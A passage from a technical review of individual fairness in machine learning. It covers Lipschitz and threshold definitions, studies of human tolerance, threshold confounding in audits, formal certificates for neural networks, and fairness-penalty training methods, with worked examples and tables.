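Shah asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents whether the difference between two defendants' risk scores was acceptable. Each respondent judged 200 pairs of defendants, and a metric fitted to earlier human judgements counted the defendants in every pair as similar. The median Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a difference of 0.039, and the median white respondent a difference of 0.063. The study is too small to establish that the groups differ.

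Individuals disagreed much more. By a stricter measure, which requires a respondent to accept 90% of the differences below the limit, the limits for the middle half of the Black respondents ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, and those for the middle half of the white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. An L based on one respondent could therefore be five times as large as an L based on another.

These answers fit a fixed tolerance better than a Lipschitz condition because respondents judged which differences were acceptable between similar defendants. Nobody asked them whether the limit should halve when the distance between two defendants halves. Shah calls this scaling an additional modelling assumption.

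People's tolerance also depends on what is at stake. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess fairness, participants set strict thresholds but disagreed on what those thresholds should be. Some wanted perfect fairness at first and allowed a tolerance only when they thought about feasibility. They tolerated less unfairness when they expected more harm.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a tolerance based on consequences. A case would go to review if a small change to a person's data moved them at least 15 percentile points in the ranking, which is 15 places among 100 applicants. A move that large could decide who is selected, and it should exceed ordinary noise. The third reason for the threshold is workload, since a threshold of 10 points would send about 40% of the tested changes to review, and one of 20 points about 8%. Workload is a good reason to examine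 the largest differences first, but a 14-point difference can still be unfair.

### Thresholds, neighbourhoods and tuning

ε-δ individual fairness requires that people within distance ε of each other receive outputs that differ by at most δ. It suits a regulator who can say who counts as similar and what difference is acceptable, but has no view on how the limit should vary with distance. Whether a model passes can depend heavily on ε. Benussi and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25 for networks trained without the sensitive features. At 0.25, the largest difference in outputs that they could not rule out exceeded 0.5 for every network. A difference that large would put two people on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5.

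Reporting the largest difference δ(ε) for every ε avoids choosing a single ε. It also connects the two forms, because a predictor satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L exactly when δ(ε) ≤ L·ε for every ε.

A fixed threshold is sensitive to small errors in the metric. Suppose two people have scores of 0 and 1, and δ is 0.1. If their distance is just below ε, the gap between their scores must shrink to 0.1, but if it is just above ε, the scores need not change at all. Under the Lipschitz condition, a small error in the distance changes the permitted gap only slightly.

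The threshold also indirectly affects people who are further apart than ε because, as Shah shows, the limits add up along chains of similar people. Suppose there is an applicant at every tenth of the credit scale, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Ten links connect the weakest applicant to the strongest, so their scores can differ by at most 0.5. Raising δ by 0.01 raises this limit to 0.6. If the applicant at 0.5 withdraws, the chain breaks, and the lender can give everyone below the gap a score of 0 and everyone above it a score of 1.

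Restricting the Lipschitz condition to a neighbourhood has a similar effect. The restriction changes nothing if people fill the space without gaps and distances add up along the line between any two of them, because a limit on small steps then implies the same limit on large ones. It matters when a gap separates clusters of people, as with the two clusters of borrowers, because a lender can then treat the clusters as differently as it likes. This is defensible if judgements about distant pairs are unreliable, though *On the use of graph models* presents the local version mainly as a more tractable compromise. Under total variation, people more than 1/L apart already face no limit, so a neighbourhood with a radius larger than 1/L has no further effect.

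A developer can also try several values of L and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which the model did not see in training. This is a sound way to prevent a model from fitting noise, but it is circular as a standard of fairness because the records then determine how much unequal treatment the condition permits. If past decisions treated similar people differently and the model is meant to predict those decisions, the most accurate L will be large enough to reproduce the difference. Showing the accuracy and the violations for each value and letting someone else choose is more informative, since training toward a tighter limit usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

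### When each model sets its own tolerance

Comparisons between models are unreliable if each model has a different tolerance. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in multi-task models, which use one internal representation of each input to make several predictions, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay.

Auditors of such models often derive the tolerance δ from distances within the model's own representation. A model that spreads its representations further apart then gets a larger δ. The audit measures bias as the average amount by which score differences exceed δ, so a larger δ can only lower the measured bias, even if the predictions stay the same. Ding and colleagues call this threshold confounding.

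They compared seven training methods on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, running each one seven times. The table shows four of the methods, including their own, ReLiF. The third column is an estimate, interpolated from the bias they report at five fixed tolerances.

| Method | Tolerance from its own representation | Approximate bias at that tolerance | Bias at a shared δ of 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|
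| Uncertainty | 0.416 | 0.13 | 0.209 |
| GradNorm | 0.365 | 0.14 | 0.192 |
| FairGrad | 0.394 | 0.16 | 0.229 |
| ReLiF | 0.275 | 0.22 | 0.220 |

The largest tolerance is 1.51 times the smallest. With separate tolerances, Uncertainty appears the least biased of the four methods and ReLiF by far the most. When all four share a tolerance of 0.275, GradNorm is the least biased and ReLiF is less biased than FairGrad. GradNorm has the lowest bias at all five tolerances from 0.15 to 0.45, so its rank does not depend on the choice of 0.275, which is ReLiF's own tolerance and might seem to favour that method.

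On eICU, a second set of hospital records, the method CATS moved from last of seven to first when all methods had the same tolerance of 0.06, while FairGrad moved from first to second. The new order is uncertain because the difference between CATS's bias of 0.300 and FairGrad's 0.307 is about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method.

Ding and colleagues prove that changing the tolerance δ changes the bias by at most the same amount. Moving two methods from a shared tolerance to their own tolerances therefore cannot reverse their ranking by bias if the gap in bias at the shared tolerance is larger than the two changes in tolerance added together. On MIMIC-III, GradNorm and Uncertainty differ in bias by 0.017 at the shared tolerance, while their own tolerances are 0.09 and 0.14 away from it, so this result does not rule out a reversal.

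The experiment tests comparability more than individual fairness. The audit draws two patients at random, whether or not they are similar, and compares one patient's score on one task with the other's score on a different task. Using the same δ for every method makes the methods comparable, but the difference between the two scores still does not measure unfair treatment.

A lower Lipschitz constant can safely be read as fairer only if the distances between people stay the same. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, treats a lower constant as fairer. But anonymisation alters people's recorded features, so the constant could change simply because the distances did.

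### Why a finite constant is not enough

*FairExpand* (2025) defines a model as individually fair if the Lipschitz condition holds for some L greater than 0, with no upper limit on L. Almost every model in use meets this definition. On a finite list of people, some finite L works unless two people at distance zero receive different outputs. A typical neural network also has a finite constant over all possible inputs, because each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, though the exact constant is hard to compute.

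*On the use of graph models* sets a limit, but applies it to the 99th percentile of the ratios rather than the largest ratio, to get a more stable measurement. With 1,000 people, nearly 5,000 pairs can then exceed the limit by any amount.

A predictor with a finite Lipschitz constant can still behave almost like a cut-off. Suppose a lender approves an applicant at position x on the credit scale with probability 1/(1 + e^(−400(x − 0.5))). The curve is smooth, with L = 100, but an applicant at 0.495 has a 12% chance of approval and one at 0.505 has an 88% chance.

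A predictor can have a small Lipschitz constant and still discriminate openly. Suppose a lender approves members of one race with probability 0.7 and everyone else with probability 0.3, ignoring all other information. If the metric includes race as a feature equal to 0 or 1, people of different races are at least 1 apart, so the smallest valid L is at most 0.4 and the lender passes the test L ≤ 1. If the metric gives race zero weight, two applicants who differ only in race are at distance zero, and no finite L satisfies the condition. A finite constant guarantees equal outputs for people at distance zero, but the outputs for any other pair can differ by up to L times the distance between them.

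## Proofs about particular trained networks

A lender that has trained a model and chosen a metric still has to check whether the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Testing the pairs in its records gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. A certificate is a proof that a trained model has no violation larger than a stated size within a stated set of inputs. To certify the full Lipschitz condition, the proof must cover every possible pair of people.

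### An exact formula for linear scores

For a linear score f(x) = w·x under the Mahalanobis distance √((x−y)ᵀS(x−y)), the Lipschitz constant is

L = √(wᵀS⁻¹w).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If v = x − y is the difference between two people, then

w·v = (S^(−1/2)w)·(S^(1/2)v) ≤ √(wᵀS⁻¹w) · √(vᵀSv),

and the last factor is the distance between them. The two sides are equal when v points in the direction S⁻¹w, so no smaller constant works.

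Suppose w = (0.3, 0.1) and S is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04. Then L = √(0.3²/1 + 0.1²/0.04) = √0.34 ≈ 0.58. Under Euclidean distance, the constant is √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. The task metric gives the second feature little weight, so people who differ only in that feature are close together, and their predictions must be similar. An auditor who set a limit of 0.5 but measured Euclidean distance would pass a model that fails under the task metric.

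A Euclidean constant K implies that L is at most K/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. Here the bound is 0.32/0.2 ≈ 1.6, nearly three times the true value of L. The bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and L can too. If the second entry of S were 0.0001 instead of 0.04, L would be about 10, while the Euclidean constant would still be 0.32.

If S gives a direction zero weight, S⁻¹ does not exist. People who differ only in that direction are at distance zero, so no finite L works unless the score is constant in that direction. A Euclidean bound, however small, only limits the slope in that direction and cannot show that it is exactly zero. If the 0.04 in the example were zero, the second entry of w would also have to be zero for a finite L to work, and L would then be 0.3.

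Metrics with such directions are common in fairness work. To build their Mahalanobis metric, Benussi and colleagues train a model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, then give zero weight to the directions this model uses. A network has a finite L under this metric only if its output stays constant along those directions, which almost never happens with ordinary training. The ε-δ form can still give a finite answer, because people's features lie in a limited range.

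### Bounding L for a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds constants, and usually applies an activation function to each of the results, which are called neurons. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, the network is a linear function and the formula above applies, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. Computing L exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, as Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024) note in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, so researchers usually look for an upper bound.

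A small network with two features, x₁ and x₂, shows how the methods differ. The first layer multiplies the features by 10 and 0.1 and applies ReLU. The output layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10 and adds them. The output is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), so L is √2 ≈ 1.41 under the Euclidean distance.

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' operator norms. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so L can't exceed this product. In the example, both norms are about 10, which gives a bound of 100, about 70 times too large. The first layer stretches x₁ the most and the second layer stretches what comes from x₂ the most, so no single change in the input receives both stretches in full, but the product is computed as if one did. Using this bound with a Mahalanobis metric requires multiplying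 the first layer's matrix by S^(−1/2) before taking its norm.

The bound can be much tighter for networks trained to keep it small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, applied the bound to a classifier of handwritten digits with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. They proved for 95.74% of 10,000 test images that no small change could alter the classification. Deliberate attacks showed that the true figure was at most 1.72 percentage points higher.

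Tobler and colleagues also found that certifiers can produce false proofs. Power iteration, a common way to compute an operator norm, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. It approaches the norm from below, so if it stops early, the reported L is too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix M with MᵀM several times and approaches the norm from above. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose norm is 3, power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 2.24 and then 2.98, while Gram iteration gives 3.16 and then 3.01.

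An earlier certifier also had a bug that a dishonest developer could exploit. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true L essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed a tiny L and certified almost every test image. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, they found a small change that altered the classification despite the certificate.

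Another approach uses the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives. On a range of inputs without gaps, L is the largest norm the Jacobian reaches. Jia and colleagues compute the Jacobian at the training inputs and add its largest norm to the training loss. They call this norm a Lipschitz bound, but it is only an estimate, because a valid bound has to cover every possible input and the network may be steeper between the training inputs. For example, the near-cut-off curve 1/(1 + e^(−400(x − 0.5))) has L = 100, but its slope is below 0.000001 everywhere outside the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. A lender that checked the slope only at its applicants' inputs, and had no applicants in that interval, would conclude that L was almost zero.

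Semidefinite bounds account for how the layers interact. If the input to a ReLU changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then Δh² ≤ Δh·Δz. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, can combine these inequalities for all the neurons to find the smallest L that the method can establish from them. In the small network, this gives exactly √2. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, so the method soon requires a lot of computation.

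Mixed-integer programs treat each ReLU exactly. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program describes its output h with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. When a is 1, these constraints force h = z, and when a is 0, they force h = 0. To test fairness, the program contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and maximises the difference between their outputs while keeping their distance at most ε. A solver works through combinations of the 0–1 variables, which can take exponential time. It maintains an upper limit on the answer throughout, so stopping early still gives a valid certificate.

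The result is the largest difference δ for one chosen ε, which does not bound L. The network certificates described below all have this form or a weaker one, so none of them proves the full Lipschitz condition.

### Proofs for every pair and for one person

A global certificate covers every pair of valid inputs, including inputs that match no real person. A local certificate covers one particular person paired with anyone similar to them. In 2020, John and colleagues gave global proofs for linear models and for kernel models, which score a person by comparing them with people in the training data.

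For linear models, a mixed-integer program gives an exact answer. For polynomial kernels, the difference between two people's scores is a polynomial in their features, and John and colleagues bound this polynomial by writing it as a sum of squares plus a constant. For example, x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1, which is never less than 1. Finding suitable squares means solving a semidefinite program. Squares of higher degree give tighter bounds, but the procedure may never reach a definite answer.

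Their experiments tested only whether changing a sensitive attribute could change a decision. All four linear models trained with the attribute had violations. One predicted a high income for a white, married, 60-year-old professional who worked eight hours a week, and a low income when his race was changed to "Other". The four linear models trained with the attribute masked all passed. On the German Credit data, 50,000 random tests per model found no violations, even for two models where the verifier had found one.

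The polynomial models show the limits of this method. Verification took about 78 minutes on German Credit, which has 20 features, but no more than 34 seconds on data sets with 8 to 10 features. For two of the data sets, the verifier could not determine whether models trained with the attribute masked were fair, although their outputs cannot depend on that attribute.

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) gave local certificates for neural networks and divided the work between three parties. A regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar. The rule might cover people who match on every category except race and whose numerical features differ by at most a set amount. A data producer trains an encoder that gives similar people similar codes. A data consumer, such as a lender, then trains a classifier on the codes.

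To certify a decision about an applicant, the producer uses a mixed-integer program to find the greatest possible distance between the applicant's code and that of any similar person. The consumer then proves that its classifier makes the same decision for every code within that distance. The consumer does not need to know the regulator's rule or see the original data. The whole process took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the data. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest producer could still defeat the scheme.

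The table compares their training method with ordinary training, as measured on people who were not in the training data. The rule in the first row uses only categories, and the rules in the other rows also allow small numerical differences.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, categories only | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% | 100% |
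| Adult | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| German Credit | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Crime | 84.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 63.3% |
| Law School | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

When the rule allows small differences in numerical features, a classifier that uses those features usually cannot be certified for every possible person, because some people will be so close to the decision boundary that someone similar to them is on the other side. The certified share therefore partly measures how many people in the test data are far from the boundary. The true share treated fairly may also be higher than the certified share, because the consumer has to consider codes that do not belong to any similar person.

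*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended local certificates to images. It uses a generative model to describe which images show similar people, and smoothing, which tests a model under random noise. Such proofs hold with high probability rather than certainty.

### Global certificates for networks

Local certificates cannot rule out unfair treatment of the next applicant. In 2022, Benussi and colleagues gave global certificates for neural networks, using a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network. The final layer converts a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. A linear program cannot represent this curve exactly, so the method encloses it between two chains of line segments, with an error of about 0.00001.

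They also approximate the Mahalanobis distance, but less precisely. The differences permitted within distance ε form an ellipsoid, which they replace with the box that surrounds it. In two dimensions, the corners of the box are at √2 times the permitted distance. With the 40 features of their income data, the corners can be at about six times that distance. The certificate is still valid, but it covers many pairs that are not similar under the metric, so δ may be much too high. The box is exact for their other metric, which is the largest weighted difference in any one feature.

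They tested networks with one to four hidden layers and 8 to 64 neurons per layer, and allowed 180 seconds for each proof. The data covered income, credit card defaults, German credit risk and violent crime. The crime data describe communities, so fairness there means treating similar communities alike. Every network trained without the sensitive features had a δ above 0.5 at ε = 0.25, so deleting those features was not enough to guarantee fair treatment at that distance. Two similar people may not actually receive such different outputs, though, because δ is an upper limit that the approximations and the time limit can both raise.

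Benussi and colleagues also used the program during training. For each training example, it finds the similar person whose output differs most, and the training loss penalises that difference. Training this way took between 9 minutes and nearly 12 hours per network, while ordinary training took at most 30 seconds. On the income data, a network with 100 neurons achieved a δ of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for a method that trains toward fairness without certificates.

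With such a small δ, numerical features can barely affect the network's output. Suppose age spans five units after scaling and ε is 0.2, the value used in the training experiments. Then 25 steps cover the whole range, so age can change the output by at most 25 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.02. The network has to rely almost entirely on categories such as occupation, because people in different categories are usually too far apart for the certificate to apply. Someone who considers people in two occupations similar would need a larger ε or a different metric.

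### Certificates for a population

Global certificates also have to cover people who are very unlikely to exist. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. They propose distributional certificates, which cover the observed population and populations close to it.

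For each person x, let δ(x) be the largest difference between the output for x and the output for anyone within distance ε. (The original paper swaps δ and ε.) The certificate limits the average of δ(x) in every population within earthmover distance γ of the observed one. A larger γ protects against greater changes in who applies. As γ shrinks to zero, the certificate covers only the observed people and those similar to them.

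Wicker and colleagues bound δ(x) by interval propagation. They surround the people similar to x with a box, then calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bound is often loose, because the method treats each neuron as if it could vary independently of the others. For example, if a number z lies between 0 and 1, the method would only bound z − z between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0.

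The linear score with w = (0.3, 0.1) shows how much precision the box and the intervals can lose. At ε = 0.1, the score of anyone similar to x differs from that of x by at most 0.058. The box lets the first feature change by 0.1 and the second by 0.5 in either direction, so scores within the box cover a range of 2 × (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.16. The certified limit is nearly three times the true one.

A more serious weakness is that the certificate limits only the average of δ(x). If that average is 0.05, δ(x) could be 0.05 for everyone, or it could be 1 for 5% of people and 0 for the rest. In the second case, each person in the 5% has someone similar who receives the opposite outcome with certainty. The founding condition would rule this out for any pair at a distance below 1/L.

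The largest network with a global certificate in these studies has two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and about 4.4 million weights. Benussi and colleagues tested it on the crime data. The bound on δ was still informative after three minutes, though it tended to rise with the size of the network, probably because the solver was further from finishing. Wicker and colleagues overlook this result when they describe earlier global methods as limited to a few dozen neurons. Training for global fairness is much harder to scale. Wicker and colleagues report that it can take 12 hours for a network with 32 hidden neurons, and that their own method trains certified networks two orders of magnitude larger than earlier work did. Networks of these sizes are large enough for many tables of applicant data, but small compared with those that process images or text.

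### Proofs that a sensitive attribute makes no difference

Other work proves a narrower property, that changing only a person's sensitive attribute never changes the decision. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) test this with a solver that searches for two people who differ only in that attribute but receive different decisions. Searching over a whole network could run for days without an answer, so they divide the possible inputs into many small regions. In each region, many neurons are always inactive, and removing them makes the network much smaller without changing its outputs there. With this method, most of their queries finished within an hour.

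Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that, of the 25 networks tested, Fairify found violations in 19, could not decide on the other 6, and verified none. A network fails if any region contains a violation, so Fairify may still have proved many individual regions fair. Biswas and Rajan point out that a developer can use the results for individual regions to see where a network is unfair. A developer can also limit the test to a particular group, such as sales workers with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

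Failing the test is informative, but passing it guarantees less than the Lipschitz condition does. A network that does not receive the sensitive attribute as an input passes automatically, even if it uses other inputs that encode the attribute. Passing the test also does not limit how differently the network may treat two people of the same race whose incomes differ by one dollar.

Biswas and Rajan also offer a stricter version, which covers pairs of people who differ slightly in other features. For yes-or-no decisions, this version can be too strict, because the requirement extends through chains of similar people. If a man and a woman must receive the same decision whenever their ages differ by at most five years and they are otherwise alike, the network can pass only by ignoring age completely. The Lipschitz condition avoids this by applying to probabilities.

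Zhang and Sun try to guarantee the narrower property during training, so that no one has to verify the finished network. They start with a network that is provably fair because its outputs do not depend on the sensitive attribute. They give it small random weights and check it with a verifier, because a network with all its weights set to zero would be fair but learn poorly. They then train it with updates that they prove preserve fairness. These updates use randomised response, a privacy technique that sometimes replaces a person's true attribute with a random one.

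*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs networks that are already unfair. Its method, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data and uses interval propagation to bound the network's internal values for everyone similar to each of them. It first adjusts the earlier layers to bring those bounds closer together. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change to the final layer that guarantees the same decision for each person and everyone similar to them.

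The proof covers only those 100 people and the people similar to them. Ma and colleagues measured how often changing the sensitive attribute still altered the decision for other people. The table shows averages over nine combinations of data set and attribute.

| People | Unfair before | Unfair after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 used for the repair | 9.22% | 0% | proof |
| Whole data set | 10.56% | 0.43% | measurement |
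| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | measurement |

The repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. When only the sensitive attribute may change, anyone can check a particular person without a proof by trying every value of the attribute. A proof is more useful when numerical features may change too, because there may be too many similar people to check one by one. In six tests of this kind, such as one where working hours could differ by one hour a week, ProF again removed all unfairness for the 100 people.

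Averages also hide differences between attributes. In the income data, changing a person's race altered the repaired network's prediction for 1.48% of people, or about 720 of 48,842, down from 4.15% before the repair. These changes remained even though the repair was provably complete for the 100 people it used.

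## Experiments that train models toward the condition

Certified training proves a limit on violations, but it can take hours even for a small network. Most developers who want an individually fair model use faster methods, which penalise unequal treatment during training or adjust the scores afterwards. These methods usually make violations smaller, but they don't prove a limit on the largest one.

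### Training against the worst comparable person

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) introduced SenSR in *Training individually fair ML models with sensitive subspace robustness*. SenSR uses a task metric that assigns little or no distance to movement along directions in feature space that carry information about a sensitive attribute. A developer can find these directions as Benussi and colleagues did for their Mahalanobis metric.

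Training alternates between two steps. A search procedure, called the adversary, alters the training examples so as to make the model's loss as large as possible. It may move them by at most ε on average, so it mostly uses the cheap sensitive directions. The model then adjusts its parameters to reduce its loss on the altered examples. In symbols, the method looks for the predictor f that achieves

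min over f of max over Q of the average loss of f on Q,

where Q ranges over all populations within earthmover distance ε of the training data. If a change of neighbourhood costs nothing and increases the loss, the adversary makes that change, and the model learns to rely less on neighbourhood.

SenSR controls the loss, which depends on people's recorded outcomes as well as on the model's outputs. Its successor, SenSeI (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), compares outputs directly. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

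ρ · max E[D(f(X), f(X′))].

The maximum is over all ways of pairing each person X with a comparison person X′ that keep the average distance between them at or below ε. The developer chooses ρ, which sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy.

Both methods average their penalty over the population, so neither enforces the Lipschitz condition for every pair. A model can still treat a few people badly if this improves its accuracy enough. The adversary also searches by gradient steps and may miss the worst alteration. The unfairness it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

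### Smoothing scores over a graph

Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, leave the trained model as it is and change its scores. They treat people as the nodes of a graph and give each pair a weight W_ij, which is larger for more similar people. If the original scores are ŷ, the new scores f minimise

Σ (f_i − ŷ_i)² + λ Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

where the first sum runs over people and the second over pairs. The first sum keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and the second penalises differences between similar people. The second sum can also be written as fᵀGf. The matrix G, called the graph Laplacian, has each person's total weight on its diagonal and −W_ij everywhere else. The solution is f = (I + λG)⁻¹ŷ, so finding it takes one system of linear equations and no retraining.

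The table applies this to the three loan applicants with original scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, using the weights W_ij = e^(−5d).

| λ | A | B | C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Permitted gap | | | | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Both violations remain with λ = 0.1 and disappear with λ = 1, but λ = 1 also halves the gap between A and B, which the condition already permitted. The objective penalises every difference, even those the condition permits, so a lender has to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

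For some pairs, no λ is large enough to enforce the Lipschitz condition. Suppose two people at distance zero have scores of 0 and 1, a weight of 1 between them, and no links to anyone else. Minimising the objective leaves their scores 1/(1 + 2λ) apart. The gap is a third when λ = 1 and about 0.05 when λ = 10, but it never reaches zero, so the pair violates the condition for every finite L. A low total penalty also does not rule out a serious violation, because the penalty adds up squared differences, and one pair with a gap of 1 contributes as much as 100 equally weighted pairs with gaps of 0.1.

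Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, nevertheless describe minimising this penalty as equivalent to satisfying the Lipschitz condition. That is true only if the penalty is minimised alone, which produces a constant predictor, but their experiment trades it off against accuracy.

The experiments added the penalty to logistic regression on the German Credit data, with Euclidean distance as the metric. An earlier method applies the penalty to training data and future applicants together, so it needs the future applicants' features in advance. The proposed method applies the penalty to the training data, then fine-tunes the model on the new applicants by minimising the penalty alone. Fine-tuning all the way to the minimum would give everyone the same score, so the result depends on when fine-tuning stops.

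| Measure | No penalty | Joint penalty | Two-step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| False positive rate | 13.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| False negative rate | 51.8% | 76.3% | 74.3% |
| Same decision after swapping sex | 94.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Same decision after swapping age group | 92.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Same decision after swapping both | 88.0% | 91.5% | 89.1% |

The penalty hardly changed AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 68% to about 60%. The penalty probably drew the scores together, so fewer of them crossed the cut-off. This also explains part of the improvement in the last three rows, because if a model gives nearly everyone the same decision, swapping someone's sex or age group rarely changes it.

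Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues also propose a fairness gain score, which counts pairs of similar people who had different outcomes but receive the same prediction. The penalty raised this score by only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points for the two methods, and the researchers warn that a model can look consistent after swaps while gaining little fairness. However, they set the similarity threshold so that every pair counted as similar. A model that makes the same prediction for two people with different outcomes must be wrong about one of them, so the score can rise simply because the model makes more mistakes.

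The graph can also be too large to store. For a set of 30,488 bank customers, the matrix of weights has about 930 million entries, and a laptop with 16 GB of memory could not compute it.

### Comparing each person with a neighbourhood

The Laplacian penalty concerns pairs, so it does not directly show which individuals a model treats unusually. Zhao and Ng instead give each person a residual, the difference between that person's score and a weighted average of the scores nearby:

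r_i = f(x_i) − Σ P_ij f(x_j).

The weights P_ij are non-negative, sum to 1 for each person i, and are zero for anyone farther than τ from i. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the average squared residual.

They prove that a predictor that satisfies the Lipschitz condition within the radius has small residuals. Because the weights add up to 1, the residual is a weighted average of differences:

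r_i = Σ P_ij (f(x_i) − f(x_j)).

The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Each difference is at most L·d(x_i, x_j), and everyone who counts is within distance τ, so

|r_i| ≤ L·τ.

In the main experiments τ is 5, so for probabilities the bound is informative only if L is below 0.2.

The converse fails because differences in opposite directions cancel. A person with a score of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0 and 1 has a residual of zero, despite differing from each neighbour by 0.5. If applicants are evenly spaced along the credit scale, a linear predictor gives everyone away from the ends a residual of zero, however steep its slope. The residual measures only how far a person's score departs from the local trend, while the Lipschitz constant also depends on how steep that trend is.

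A zero residual can also mean that a person had nobody to be compared with. In the Adult income data, 1.5% of the test group had no neighbours within the radius, but in a small set of heart-attack patients, about a quarter had none. A person's residual depends on the others in the comparison group, so it can change when new people join, even if their own score stays the same.

A penalty on the average squared residual can still leave some residuals large. Zhao and Ng therefore tested penalties that give more weight to the largest residuals. In a model of employee salaries, penalising the average absolute residual left 7.6% of people with a residual above 0.05 on the logarithmic scale used for training. Penalising an approximation of the largest residual reduced this to 1.3%, but raised the average prediction error from about $8,200 to $10,900.

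### What fairness cost in accuracy

Zhao and Ng compared several methods on the Adult data using the same network, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. They measured similarity as Euclidean distance after standardising the features, removing directions that separate the average members of different sensitive groups, and applying a further transformation. A violation in the table means a residual above 0.005, not a pair that breaks the Lipschitz condition.

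| Method | Balanced accuracy | People with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| iFlipper, which changes training labels | 74.8–75.8% | 54.7–56.4% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Residual penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |

For the last two methods, they chose the λ that brought the violation rate closest to SenSeI's. At that rate, both penalties were about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than SenSeI. The residual penalty had an advantage in this test because it trains directly on the quantity being measured. The Laplacian penalty did almost as well without training directly on that quantity.

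They also measured the average difference between neighbours' scores, in a way that prevents the differences from cancelling out. The next table compares a model trained without a penalty with one trained with the strongest residual penalty they tried.

| Data | Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | AUC | 0.877 | 0.874 |
| Adult | Residual score | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Adult | Average difference between neighbours | 0.262 | 0.197 |
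| COMPAS | AUC | 0.674 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | Residual score | 0.100 | 0.0002 |
| COMPAS | Average difference between neighbours | 0.280 | 0.089 |

On Adult, the residual score fell by 81%, but the average difference between neighbours' scores fell by only 25%. On COMPAS, the residual score fell almost to zero, but neighbours' scores still differed by 0.089 on average. A model can therefore do nearly perfectly on the residual measure and still give neighbours noticeably different scores.

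The shrinkage that Shah applied to COMPAS scores is a simpler way to get the improvement on Adult. Moving every score a quarter of the way towards 0.5 would also reduce the differences between neighbours by 25%, and would leave AUC at 0.877 because the ranking would not change. A comparison that measures accuracy only by AUC or by decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 cannot distinguish a fairer model from one with less informative scores. Researchers would also need to report squared error or calibration, and include plain shrinkage as a baseline.

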